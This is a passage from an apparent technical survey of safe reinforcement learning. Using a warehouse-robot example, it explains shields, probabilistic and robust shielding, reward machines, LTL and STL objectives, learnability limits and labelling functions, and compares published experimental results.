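Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two gridworlds, a driving simulation, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shields with reported computation times each took two seconds or less to compute. In the gridworlds, only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. In the larger gridworld, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. In the driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still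 crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score.

These conditions were favourable because the abstractions in the gridworlds were exact, and the shield in Seaquest read its labels from the simulator's internal state while the agent received only screen images. But a shield may need little information. In the driving example, its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

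### Wrong labels, wrong models and failed assumptions

On the eight-cell floor, a wrong label can make the shield cause an accident. Suppose a new puddle forms in cell 5 and the labelling function misses it. In cell 2, the shield still blocks "east" and allows only "south", so it forces the robot into the puddle.

A wrong model can do the same even if every label is correct. If the robot drives east from cell 1 and rolls two cells instead of the one the model predicts, it ends up in cell 3. Cells 2 and 3 both have the label ∅, so the shield tracks the robot as being in cell 2 and commands it to drive south, which may send it sliding into the spill.

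Sometimes the labels show that the abstraction is wrong. Suppose a worker places the robot in cell 6 instead of cell 1. Its first move east produces the label {`goal`}, which is impossible under the abstraction. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent then wins the game automatically, so the shield allows every action from then on. This is mathematically consistent, because they guarantee safety only in environments that fit the abstraction. In a real warehouse, it would be better to stop the robot and alert someone.

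Specifications that state their assumptions explicitly have the same weakness. Georgescu and colleagues use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), in which a specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". If an assumption fails, the specification is true whatever the system does. In their mine example, the two pump rules conflict when high water and methane occur together, so no action satisfies both.

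When their system detects the failed assumption, one possible repair is to require pumping only when there is no methane:

`G ((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)`

The mine may then flood, but the pump will not ignite the gas. Keeping the flooding rule and relaxing the methane rule would be just as consistent. Logic alone does not determine whether a flood or an explosion is worse, so the mine's operators should rank the rules before an automatic repair relaxes one of them.

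### Shields that allow some risk

A strict shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of a slide the same as a certain slide. The winning region is empty if every action carries some small risk, and the shield may block useful actions even if only some do. Suppose a parcel in cell 3 is worth 5 extra points, and driving south from there leads to a slide 10% of the time. The strict shield never lets the robot collect the parcel. If the designer accepts a breach on 5% of trips, the robot could collect it on half of them and earn an average of 2.5 extra points per trip.

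A δ-shield is a probabilistic shield that blocks an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk achievable in the current state by more than a set amount. If that amount is 10 percentage points, the shield lets the robot enter cell 3 on every trip. The probability of at least one slide in an episode of ten trips is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Because the shield checks each action separately and doesn't limit the total risk, δ-shields guarantee no particular level of safety, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

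They also prove that a shield that uses only the agent's history and current choice cannot both guarantee a probability limit and leave every safe policy alone. In the warehouse version of their counterexample, a junction sends the robot left or right with equal probability. On each side it can take a safe action or one that always ends in a spill, and the limit on the probability of a spill is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action only on the left meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only on the right. A shield that leaves both policies alone must allow the dangerous action on each side, so it also allows a policy that takes it on both sides and always ends in a spill.

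The shield has this problem because it sees only the side that the robot actually reached and has to assume something about the other. Heck and colleagues compare several assumptions:

- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other side. It guarantees the limit but in their experiments allowed the same actions as a strict shield.
- An optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak.
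- A saturated shield picks a set of policies that is safe as a whole and to which no other policy can be added. At the junction, it could allow the dangerous action on the left and block it on the right.

The paper gives no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, so its method starts with a safe shield and gradually allows more actions, using recorded or live histories, while keeping the total risk within the limit. The resulting shields were significantly more permissive than the other safe shields, but the method may need many histories.

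A shield can also ask the agent how it plans to spend its risk. In their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a *violation budget*, which is the probability of a breach it may still incur. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that could come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

- The budget for a state must be at least the lowest breach probability achievable from that state.
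- The expected budget after the action must not exceed the current budget.

With a limit of 5%, the robot arrives in cell 2 with a budget of 0.05. It can choose between driving east and south with probability 0.5 each, assigning a budget of 0.1 to cell 3 (east) and 0 to cell 5 (south). The expected budget is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, so the shield allows this random choice. It would not allow a policy that always drives east.

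This also resolves the problem at the junction. Before the robot reaches it, the agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. The agent can follow either safe policy, but it cannot take the dangerous action on both sides. However, the decision problem is larger, because the agent now has to choose budgets as well as movements.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

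So far, we have assumed the designer knows that the robot slides 10% of the time. In practice, the designer would estimate this probability from test drives. Suppose the robot drives south from cell 3 in 100 tests and slides in seven. A shield that uses 7% as the true probability lets the robot visit cell 3 on 71% of trips (0.05/0.07). If the true probability is 10%, the robot slides on 7.1% of all trips, which exceeds the 5% limit.

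Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. For seven slides in 100 drives, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from about 3% to 14%. The robust shield uses the highest slide probability in the interval, so it allows visits to cell 3 on about 36% of trips. If the true probability is 10%, the robot slides on 3.6% of trips, which is within the limit. As more test drives narrow the interval, the shield can allow more visits.

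The full method covers every transition that matters for safety. It combines the resulting model with the rule's automaton, as in the product construction, and computes a shield that works for every set of probabilities within the intervals. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the probability of a breach stays within the limit during and after training.

For this to hold with 95% confidence overall, each interval has to be wider than in the example. With 1,000 transitions, splitting the permitted 5% error equally requires 99.995% confidence for each interval. Test data also cannot rule out an event just because it has never happened. Even if none of 100 test drives ended in a slide, the upper end of the 95% interval for the probability of a slide would be about 3.6%. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions can occur, or assume a minimum probability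 for every possible transition.

The experiments used two versions each of Media Streaming, Colour Bomb and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared a shield that used the true transition probabilities, one that used single estimates, and two robust shields, with and without prior knowledge of which transitions are possible. The shield with single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met the requirement whenever they could be constructed, which was impossible when too few samples left the probability intervals too wide. As the number of samples grew, rewards approached those under the true probabilities.

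The experimental evidence for safety is weaker than the proof. Each safety measurement used 15 evaluation episodes, and the results are averages over three random seeds. A policy that breaks a rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without breaking it. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state and simulate any action, including dangerous ones. For the robot, this would require an accurate simulation of the slope or many deliberate drives down it.

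### Learned world models and rules with memory

A game that the agent sees as images has too many states to list. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier method, addressed this by learning a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops under a sequence of actions. The network also predicts the safety cost. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates several possible futures in the world model. If too many contain a violation, a backup policy takes over.

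In this design, labels determine the costs from which the world model learns, but the shield checks actions using predicted costs rather than labels. The world model can therefore learn labelling mistakes as well as make its own. Any safety guarantee requires the model to be sufficiently accurate, which is hard to verify for a large neural network.

*RECREG* develops this approach for rules with memory, such as the washing rule. The agent learns one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of a breach. At step t, the shield checks whether the probability of a breach would be below an allowance εₜ if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If so, the shield permits the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. To limit the total risk to ε, the designer chooses allowances that add up to at most ε.

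A two-step example contradicts the paper's theorem that this is sufficient if the backup policy alone would keep the risk below ε from the start. Let ε be 10%, with an allowance of 5% for each step. On the first step, every action carries a 9% risk. On the second, the agent can choose between an action with no risk and one with a 4% risk. The backup policy alone has a total risk of 9%, so the theorem's conditions hold. On the first step, the backup policy acts because 9% exceeds the allowance. On the second, the shield permits the 4% action. If the agent takes it, the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6%.

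The proof does not account for the backup policy's actions carrying more risk than their allowances, which can happen. A correct condition is that the backup policy's risk from the start plus the sum of all the allowances is at most ε. If the backup policy can avoid every breach, this is the same as the original condition.

The method's three modes differ in how the shield obtains its probabilities. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them from experience, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly. Without a known model, the guarantee takes effect only late in training. The model-based mode must first visit every state-action pair often enough to make its estimates accurate. With 100 states, five actions, a 20-step horizon, an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the required number of visits gives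 about 3.7 billion per pair if its unstated constant is 1.

When the shield rejects an action, the agent learns a value of 0 for it. This discourages unsafe choices only if rewards are never negative. If the warehouse robot lost a point for every step before delivery, a value of 0 could make a rejected action look better than a permitted one.

In the experiments with small, discrete environments, *RECREG* achieved the required safety probability in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mainly in the larger of these environments. Seven other methods, including Lagrangian ones, were less consistent, and those that met the requirement often had lower returns. The paper also compares the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that uses violation budgets and is also given the true probabilities. Each cell gives the return followed by the measured safety probability.

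| Environment | Required safety | RECREG, exact mode | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.933 / 0.978 |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RECREG earned higher returns than ProbShield in all four environments. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, within the reported margin of error. In theory, budgets allow better policies than fixed allowances, but the agent still has to learn them. The paper attributes ProbShield's lower returns to its larger set of choices, which makes learning harder.

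For image-based tasks, the researchers combined the method with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains policies inside it. They tested two rules in Seaquest. The surfacing rule forbids the submarine from running out of oxygen, getting hit, or resurfacing without a rescued diver on board. The deadline rule requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table gives the average return and the violation rate (in units of 10⁻⁴) over five random seeds.

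| Method | Surfacing rule: return | Violations | Deadline rule: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with Lagrangian | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 506 | 25.6 | 80 | 16.8 |
| CPO | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

Under both rules, RECREG had the highest returns but AMBS had fewer violations. For the deadline rule, their returns differed by less than either method's standard error. The surfacing rule largely describes good play, which explains why the unconstrained agent had almost as few violations as the shielded ones. The deadline rule is a better test of shielding, and both shields cut its violation rate by more than 85% without reducing the return.

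The theorem gives no useful safety guarantee in these Seaquest experiments. The shield used a fixed allowance of 0.01 per step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the allowances could add up to 270, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. The results are evidence that the method often works with a learned model, but not that it guarantees safety.

### What a strict shield cannot achieve

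The best policy under a strict shield can differ from the best policy under an expected-cost budget. In the two-action example from *ProSh*, the best policy within the budget chooses each action half the time. A strict shield blocks the costly action, so training cannot produce this policy. Similarly, in the example of the parcel in cell 3, the robot should visit the cell on half of its trips under an expected-cost budget of 0.05 for spills, but the strict shield allows no visits.

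Defenders of strict shields can reply that this is what the shield is for. *RECREG* describes expected-cost limits as often inappropriate in highly safety-critical settings. The best policy in the two-action example takes the costly action by design in half of all episodes, which may be acceptable for tyre wear but not for hitting a worker. The two methods solve different problems, so the designer has to decide whether the warehouse needs a limit on expected cost or a strict ban on the costly action.

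*ProSh* offers a shield for designers who want an expected-cost budget. It constrains the probabilities of actions instead of blocking actions outright. The agent has a remaining cost budget and proposes a probability for each action. If the expected cost would exceed the budget, the shield shifts probability to the action it estimates to be safest until the expected cost is within budget. If the robot in cell 2 had a budget of 0.05 and proposed to always drive east, the shield would make it drive east or south with equal probability.

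ProSh has no model of the environment. It learns a *cost critic*, a function that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the critic's error is at most Δ, the agent's expected cost can exceed its starting budget by up to

2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

With γ_c = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the excess can be as large as 20, twice the budget of 10 that the researchers used in some tasks. Because Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, a bad estimate in one corner of the warehouse can weaken the guarantee everywhere. The proof that shielding does not exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't apply to a floor where the robot might slide.

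The experiments compared ProSh with five other methods on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds. ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training in the two tasks that limit speed, and after a short initial period in the two that require the robot to circle inside a boundary. It was less reliable in the two tasks that require reaching a goal among hazards, though still safer than every method except PPO-Saute, which earned almost no reward in those tasks. PPO-Saute stayed within the limit in all six tasks and earned the highest reward in one. The paper presents these results in graphs and text, without a table of costs, so the size of the remaining violations is hard to judge.

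## Rewards written over propositions

Costs, monitors and shields use labels to describe what the robot must avoid. A *reward machine* can use the same labels to describe what the robot should achieve. It is a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs reward on its transitions.

### A reward machine for deliveries

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* defines a reward machine by a set of states U, a transition function δᵤ : U × 2^AP → U and a reward function δᵣ : U × U → ℝ. U includes an initial state, an accepting state for a completed task and a rejecting state for an irreversible failure.

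Suppose the robot's task is to reach the delivery point without entering a spill. Three states are enough for this task. Each cell in the table below gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | Label has `spill` | Label has `goal` | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| en route | failed, 0 | delivered, 1 | en route, 0 |
| delivered | delivered, 0 | delivered, 0 | delivered, 0 |
| failed | failed, 0 | failed, 0 | failed, 0 |

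On the label trace {`fast`}, {`spill`}, ∅, {`clean_room`, `human_near`}, {`goal`}, the machine moves to "failed" at step 1 and gives no reward for the delivery at step 4.

This reward depends on history, which is a problem for ordinary learning algorithms. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If 30% of the trips that reach the last cell before the delivery point have had a spill, the estimate for the final move settles near 0.7, which is wrong for every trip.

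The remedy is the product construction used for monitors. The algorithm stores estimates for pairs (s, u), where u is the machine's state, so the final move is worth 1 in "en route" and 0 in "failed". Neural-network algorithms such as PPO can take u as an extra input. Learning doesn't require transition probabilities, because the environment supplies s′ and the program computes u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)).

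### From a formula to a reward

The designer can also write a formula and let software build the automaton. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual route in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions, so that a high total roughly corresponds to acceptance by the automaton.
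4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

For the delivery task, the formula is `¬spill U goal` and the automaton has the three states above. A task that never ends, such as `G F wash` (keep returning to the washing station forever), needs a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite trace if the trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. The usual reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state.

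*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses a variant that also lets the agent commit. The formula `F G clean_room` requires the robot to eventually enter the clean room and stay there for good. Its automaton has a jump that reads no label, and the agent decides when to take it. After the jump, any label without `clean_room` means failure.

The third step has caused the most trouble. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues first proposed LTL objectives for model-free reinforcement learning in 2014, using rewards from another type of automaton. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the translation.

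### When the quick, risky route earns more

Suppose the robot has two routes. The quick one takes 10 steps but ends in a spill on 10% of trips, while the slow one takes 40 steps and never ends in a spill. A delivery at step k has a discounted reward of γ^k, so the expected returns are as follows.

| Route | Probability of satisfying `¬spill U goal` | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
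| quick | 0.9 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| slow | 1 | 0.669 | 0.961 |

With γ = 0.99, an agent that learns perfectly takes the quick, risky route on every trip. The slow route has the higher return only if γ³⁰ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.9965. If the quick route's risk were 1%, γ would have to exceed about 0.9997. The right discount factor therefore depends on a risk that the designer usually doesn't know before training.

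Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards solves this in general. For any reward machine and any discount factor below 1, they construct transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to reach the goal. One action either reaches the goal at once or fails permanently. The other leads to a waiting area from which the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, but the wait can be made as long as necessary.

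For example, if a gate opens with probability 1% at each step and γ is 0.99, a delivery through the gate is certain to happen eventually but is worth only about 0.5. A gamble that delivers immediately with probability 60% is worth more, at 0.6. The theorem also covers reward functions with unlimited memory, and a similar proof works for safety rules.

Jackermeier and Abate discount every step anyway, because they want agents that finish quickly, and they acknowledge that the resulting policy may not maximize the probability of success. Discounting is reasonable for deliveries, since a late parcel is worth less. But the discount factor γ then also determines how many steps of delay the robot will accept to avoid a spill, and designers rarely choose γ with that in mind.

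### Alternatives to discounting every step

One alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from the delivery onward, the average equals the probability of success, which is 0.9 for the quick route and 1 for the slow one. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for staying safe.

Maximizing average reward, with a reward of 1 per wash, can fail for `G F wash`, which requires the robot to wash infinitely often. Suppose one washing station has a 10% chance of stranding the robot forever and otherwise lets it wash at every step. Another is reliable but so distant that the robot washes once every 100 steps. The expected averages are 0.9 and 0.01, although only the second station guarantees that the robot keeps washing. For any single reward machine over labels, Alur and colleagues can construct an environment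 with this kind of failure. They left open whether a machine tailored to the known states of one environment could avoid it.

*Eventual discounting* instead applies the discount only at visits to accepting states, so the steps between visits cost nothing. Jackermeier and Abate adapt a bound from earlier work on how far the reward-maximising policy can fall short of the highest possible probability of success:

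shortfall ≤ 2 log(1/γ) · O

Here O is the expected number of visits to accepting states in failed runs, maximized over policies. In the delivery task, a failed run never reaches the accepting state, so O is 0 and there is no shortfall. For `G F wash`, a run can collect several rewards for washing and then fail. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 10 percentage points if O is 5, and the bound gives no guarantee if O is 50.

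### Rewards for going in circles

Many designers also reward partial progress, because an agent that earns nothing until its first delivery may take a long time to learn. Suppose a designer adds 0.2 each time the washing monitor moves from "contaminated" to "clean". If the robot can drive from the washing station to a puddle and back in four steps, repeating the loop forever has a discounted value of about 4.9 at γ = 0.99. A delivery that ends the episode is worth at most 1, so the robot keeps getting dirty and washing.

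The designer can remove the incentive by also charging for lost progress. Let Φ(u) be a number that measures progress in machine state u, and let each transition from u to u′ add

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

Quint and colleagues' dense cost has the same form. Over n steps, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀), because the terms in between cancel. If Φ is never negative, the additions over a loop back to the starting state cannot sum to more than 0. Φ should also be 0 wherever an episode ends, or the agent could gain reward by stopping in a state where Φ is high.

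### What finite data cannot guarantee

Even with the right objective, an agent must learn from finitely many steps. A common standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

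*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. This excludes both `F goal` and `G ¬spill`.

Their argument can be told with a robot in a loading bay that must press one of two unmarked buttons at every step. One opens a gate to the delivery point and the other opens a gate into a spill, each with probability p per press. Until a gate opens, the robot can only guess which button is right. After N presses, the probability that no gate has opened is (1 − p)^N, so the algorithm needs at least

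N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 5%, that is about 2,300 presses if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every environment.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. They trace this to a lack of robustness. A robot that stays parked forever is certain to slide into a spill eventually if the probability of sliding is one in a million per step, but it is safe if that probability is exactly zero. No finite set of observations without a slide can distinguish the two cases.

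A time limit removes this difficulty. The parked robot has a 0.02% chance of sliding within 200 steps, so mistaking that risk for zero hardly matters. "No spill in the first 200 steps" is therefore learnable, while `G ¬spill` isn't. Yang and colleagues list other ways to remove the difficulty, such as knowing the smallest transition probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust shields use this kind of prior knowledge.

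Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the two-button problem and a second environment. For the two-button problem, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and used between 10 and 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose sharply as p fell. A designer who doesn't know p can't tell from the number of samples alone whether training has run long enough.

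A weaker guarantee is convergence in the limit, which ensures nothing after any finite number of samples. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) achieves it for goal-reaching tasks with Quasar, an undiscounted version of Q-learning. The algorithm fixes the value of goal states at 1 and failure states at 0, and moves every other estimate toward the value of the next state. In the two-route example, the estimates would converge to 0.9 and 1, so the agent would choose the slow route.

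The guarantee holds only if the agent must eventually reach a terminal state. If the robot could circle the aisles indefinitely, the update rule would allow a value of 1 for every cell in the loop, because each cell's value would match that of the next. A battery that always runs out would ensure that the robot eventually stops. Another remedy is to merge each region where the agent can remain into a single state, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible. On a standard set of verification benchmarks, a variant of Quasar that updates values backward through each episode reached the optimal value every time. It used orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method, which has to estimate the transition probabilities.

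### Measuring how far a rule is from failing

True-or-false propositions do not show how close the agent is to a threshold. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) replaces them with inequalities over real-valued signals, such as d > 1.5 for the distance to a person, and attaches time intervals to its operators. Each formula also has a *robustness*, a number that is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails.

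The robustness of the proposition d > 1.5 is d − 1.5. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

In the teaching slides *Temporal Logic Constrained RL*, Linard (2022) recommends using robustness as the reward. One exercise uses a signal x that starts at 1.3, peaks at 2.4 on step 5 and ends at 1.7. The robustness of "x is above 2 throughout steps 0 to 10" is −0.7, because the first value is 0.7 below 2. The robustness of "x is above 2 at some point from step 2 to step 5" is 0.4, because the peak is 0.4 above 2.

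An STL reward based on the remaining distance can make learning easier. The proposition `goal` gives the same label to a robot 20 m from the delivery point and one 2 m away. The STL reward is higher for the second robot, so the agent can start learning before its first delivery. The distance has to be measured along the aisles, though, or the reward will draw the robot toward a wall with the delivery point behind it.

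The margin can also mislead when a rule combines different quantities. For the speed rule, "never faster than 1 m/s within 1.5 m of a person", the robustness at one step is

max(1 − v, d − 1.5)

where v is the speed in metres per second. The table shows how it changes for a robot at 1.4 m/s when the programmer switches the speed to kilometres per hour.

| Distance to the worker | Robustness, speed in m/s | Robustness, speed in km/h |
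|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 m | −0.4 | −1.3 |

In the first version, moving a metre closer to the worker barely changes the score, because the formula compares metres with metres per second as if they were the same unit. Dividing each quantity by a typical range would remove the dependence on units, but someone has to choose the ranges.

Averaging robustness can also make the reward favour a policy that breaks the rule. Suppose one policy always keeps 0.1 m more than the required distance from people, while another keeps 3 m more on 90% of trips but comes 1 m too close on the other 10%. Their average robustness is 0.1 and 2.6, so the second policy earns more reward. Capping the margin at 0.1 reverses the order in this case, since the second policy's average falls to −0.01. A cap also stops the agent from taking long detours to gain unnecessary distance.

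### Recent experiments and the labels they assume

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate train one agent to follow formulas it has not seen before. Each path through a formula's automaton becomes a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The agent trains on random sequences. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for hitting a forbidden label, which ends the episode. Given a new formula, the agent estimates the value of each sequence and follows the best one.

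They compared the method with two earlier ones after 15 million training steps, using five random seeds and 500 episodes per seed. The table gives the range of success rates across the tasks in each environment.

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid (5 tasks) | 0.41–0.79 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| ZoneEnv, a robot among coloured zones (6 tasks) | 0.14–0.93 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.90–0.98 |
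| FlatWorld, with overlapping zones (5 tasks) | 0.07–1.00 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.86–1.00 |

DeepLTL had or tied for the highest success rate in all 16 tasks, and it needed the fewest steps in every LetterWorld and ZoneEnv task. These are strong results for following instructions, but a success rate of 0.90 would be poor for a safety rule. The success rate also does not distinguish an agent that ran out of time from one that entered a forbidden zone.

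The training reward can also favour a risky route. In the two-route example with γ = 0.99, suppose the spill happens at step 5 and carries a penalty of 1. The quick route's return falls from 0.814 to 0.719, which is still above the slow route's 0.669.

Most of this work assumes that the labels are correct.

| Work | Assumed labelling function |
|---|---|
| Jackermeier and Abate | an exact function from the state to its true propositions |
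| Yang and colleagues | an exact function from the state to its true propositions |
| Chang and Bansal | the learner knows which states are goals and which are failures |
| *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* | noisy detections, which the agent converts into probabilities |

### Safety inside the reward or outside it

The delivery machine puts safety into the reward, because a spill forfeits the delivery. This approach is simple and works with any learning algorithm, without a multiplier to tune or a shield to compute. It also lets the agent consider safety when choosing how to do a task. In one of Jackermeier and Abate's examples, the agent may go to either a green or a yellow zone but must avoid blue, and yellow is the better choice because the route there is safer. A designer can also add such a reward to an existing agent from outside, as with restraining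 bolts, which use their own set of features.

The main objection is that a penalty reduces the agent's reward when it breaks a rule but doesn't limit how often it does so. In the two-route example, a spill penalty above about 1.5 makes the agent choose the slow route. If the risk on the quick route were 1% instead of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed about 24.

The same penalty can also lead to different behavior in different buildings. With a penalty of 2, the robot accepts a detour of 30 steps to avoid a 10% risk of a spill. If the safe route takes 110 steps instead of 40, its return falls to 0.33, while the quick route still returns 0.62, so the robot takes the risk. The penalty needed to make the robot take the detour also depends on the task reward. Raising the reward for a delivery from 1 to 10 raises that penalty from 1.5 to 15 in the original example.

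With a separate constraint, the designer can change the task reward without changing the safety limit. In Goodall and colleagues' Pac-Man example, the reward is 100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise, and "avoid the ghost" is a separate property that the policy must satisfy. Logging the cost separately during training also lets the designer see a rise in spills that a rise in deliveries could hide in a single total.

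Separation also has difficulties. Lagrange multipliers can oscillate, and shields need a model. A well-chosen fixed penalty can also do about as well as a constraint, as it did in Mestres and colleagues' squatting task.

For the warehouse, it makes sense to put deliveries, their order and partial progress in the reward machine, and the spill and speed rules in separate constraints or a shield. The "failed" state can stay in the reward machine, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid spills even when the cost budget would allow one. But the designer should set the acceptable risk through the constraint, where it doesn't depend on the length of a detour or the value of a parcel.

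## Labelling observations or labelling the underlying state

Costs, monitors, shields and reward machines all use the propositions that the labelling function L returns. Formal papers usually define L on the underlying state, which includes details such as a puddle behind a shelf. A labelling program on a real robot has only sensor readings, so a puddle that affects none of them can't affect the label.

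### What the labelling function can read

A simulator stores the true state as variables, so code in the simulator can look up whether a patch of floor is wet. A real robot can use its current observation alone, or combine it with earlier ones to work out which states are still possible. A *belief* is a probability for each possible state, given everything the robot has observed and done. Some robots compress their observations into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute. The warehouse can also install sensors that only the monitor reads, such as a ceiling camera.

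| Input of L | Does the label match the facts? | Available after deployment? | Can the agent learn to avoid the cost? | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true state | yes, if the simulator is accurate | no | only as far as its observations reveal the cause | easy: every variable has a name |
| current observation | only if the observation settles the question | yes | yes, but it may also learn to avoid the observation | easy: one record gives one label |
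| history or belief | at least as well as one observation, if the model is right | yes, with memory and usually a model | yes, if the agent has the same memory | harder: the auditor needs the history and the model |
| latent state | only if training preserved the relevant facts | yes | only if the latent state preserves the cause | hard: the numbers have no names |
| separate sensors | as well as those sensors measure them | yes, while they stay installed | only if its own observations are related to the cause | fairly easy: an independent record exists |

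One labelling function can use different inputs for different propositions.

### When an observation determines the label

Let O(o | s) be the probability that the robot receives observation o in state s. A function M that reads only the current observation can return the same label as L in every state if and only if, for every observation o and all reachable states s and s′,

O(o | s) > 0 and O(o | s′) > 0 together imply L(s) = L(s′)

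M can label every state correctly only if no two states with different labels produce the same observation. Otherwise, M would return the same answer for both states and be wrong about one of them. When this condition holds, M can look up any state that produces an observation o and return that state's label.

This requirement differs from the earlier test of whether the labels separate histories that deserve different verdicts. Labels can pass that test even when the sensors cannot supply them.

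An observation can determine the value of one proposition but not another. A position reading determines `clean_room`, provided the floor plan is correct. A laser scan does not determine `human_near`, because a worker 1.2 m away behind a shelf produces the same scan as an empty space there. If a wall made it impossible to stand behind the shelf, the scan would be enough, so the building matters as well as the sensors. Random sensor error can also leave the value uncertain, even where the view is clear.

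Remembering earlier observations can help. If the scanner showed the worker walking behind the shelf two seconds ago, the history distinguishes two situations that look the same in the current scan. The same condition then applies to histories, so no history may be compatible with two current states that have different labels.

### A dark patch that is wet 20% of the time

Suppose a cheaper version of the robot has a forward camera instead of a moisture sensor. On camera, a puddle and an old stain both look like a dark patch, and 20% of dark patches are wet. A labelling function that uses only the camera image therefore gives wet and dry dark patches the same label.

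If the labelling function returns {`spill`} for a dark patch, a strict shield blocks every dark patch, including the 80% that are dry. If it returns ∅, the robot may drive through all of them, and the function misses every spill among them. The second function is right about 80 patches in 100 and the first about only 20, so accuracy is a poor guide to which is safer. Blocking is the better choice if entering a spill is more than five times as bad as a detour, because a 20% chance of entering a spill is then worse than a certain detour.

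The choice also changes what a cost budget means. Suppose there is one dark patch on the direct route, crossing it saves time, and the budget is 0.05 spills per trip. An agent that crosses as often as its budget allows produces these results:

| Source of the `spill` label | Average measured cost of crossing | Trips that cross the patch | Trips with a real spill | Trips with a spill in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
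| camera, dark means `spill` | 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| camera, dark means ∅ | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| true state, in simulation | 0.2 | 25% | 5% | 5% |

The budget limits what the designer intended only if the labels come from the true state. The agent still can't tell a wet patch from a dry one, but it learns the average risk. However, it learns that average from the simulator. If 40% of dark patches in the real warehouse are wet, the same policy enters a spill on 10% of trips.

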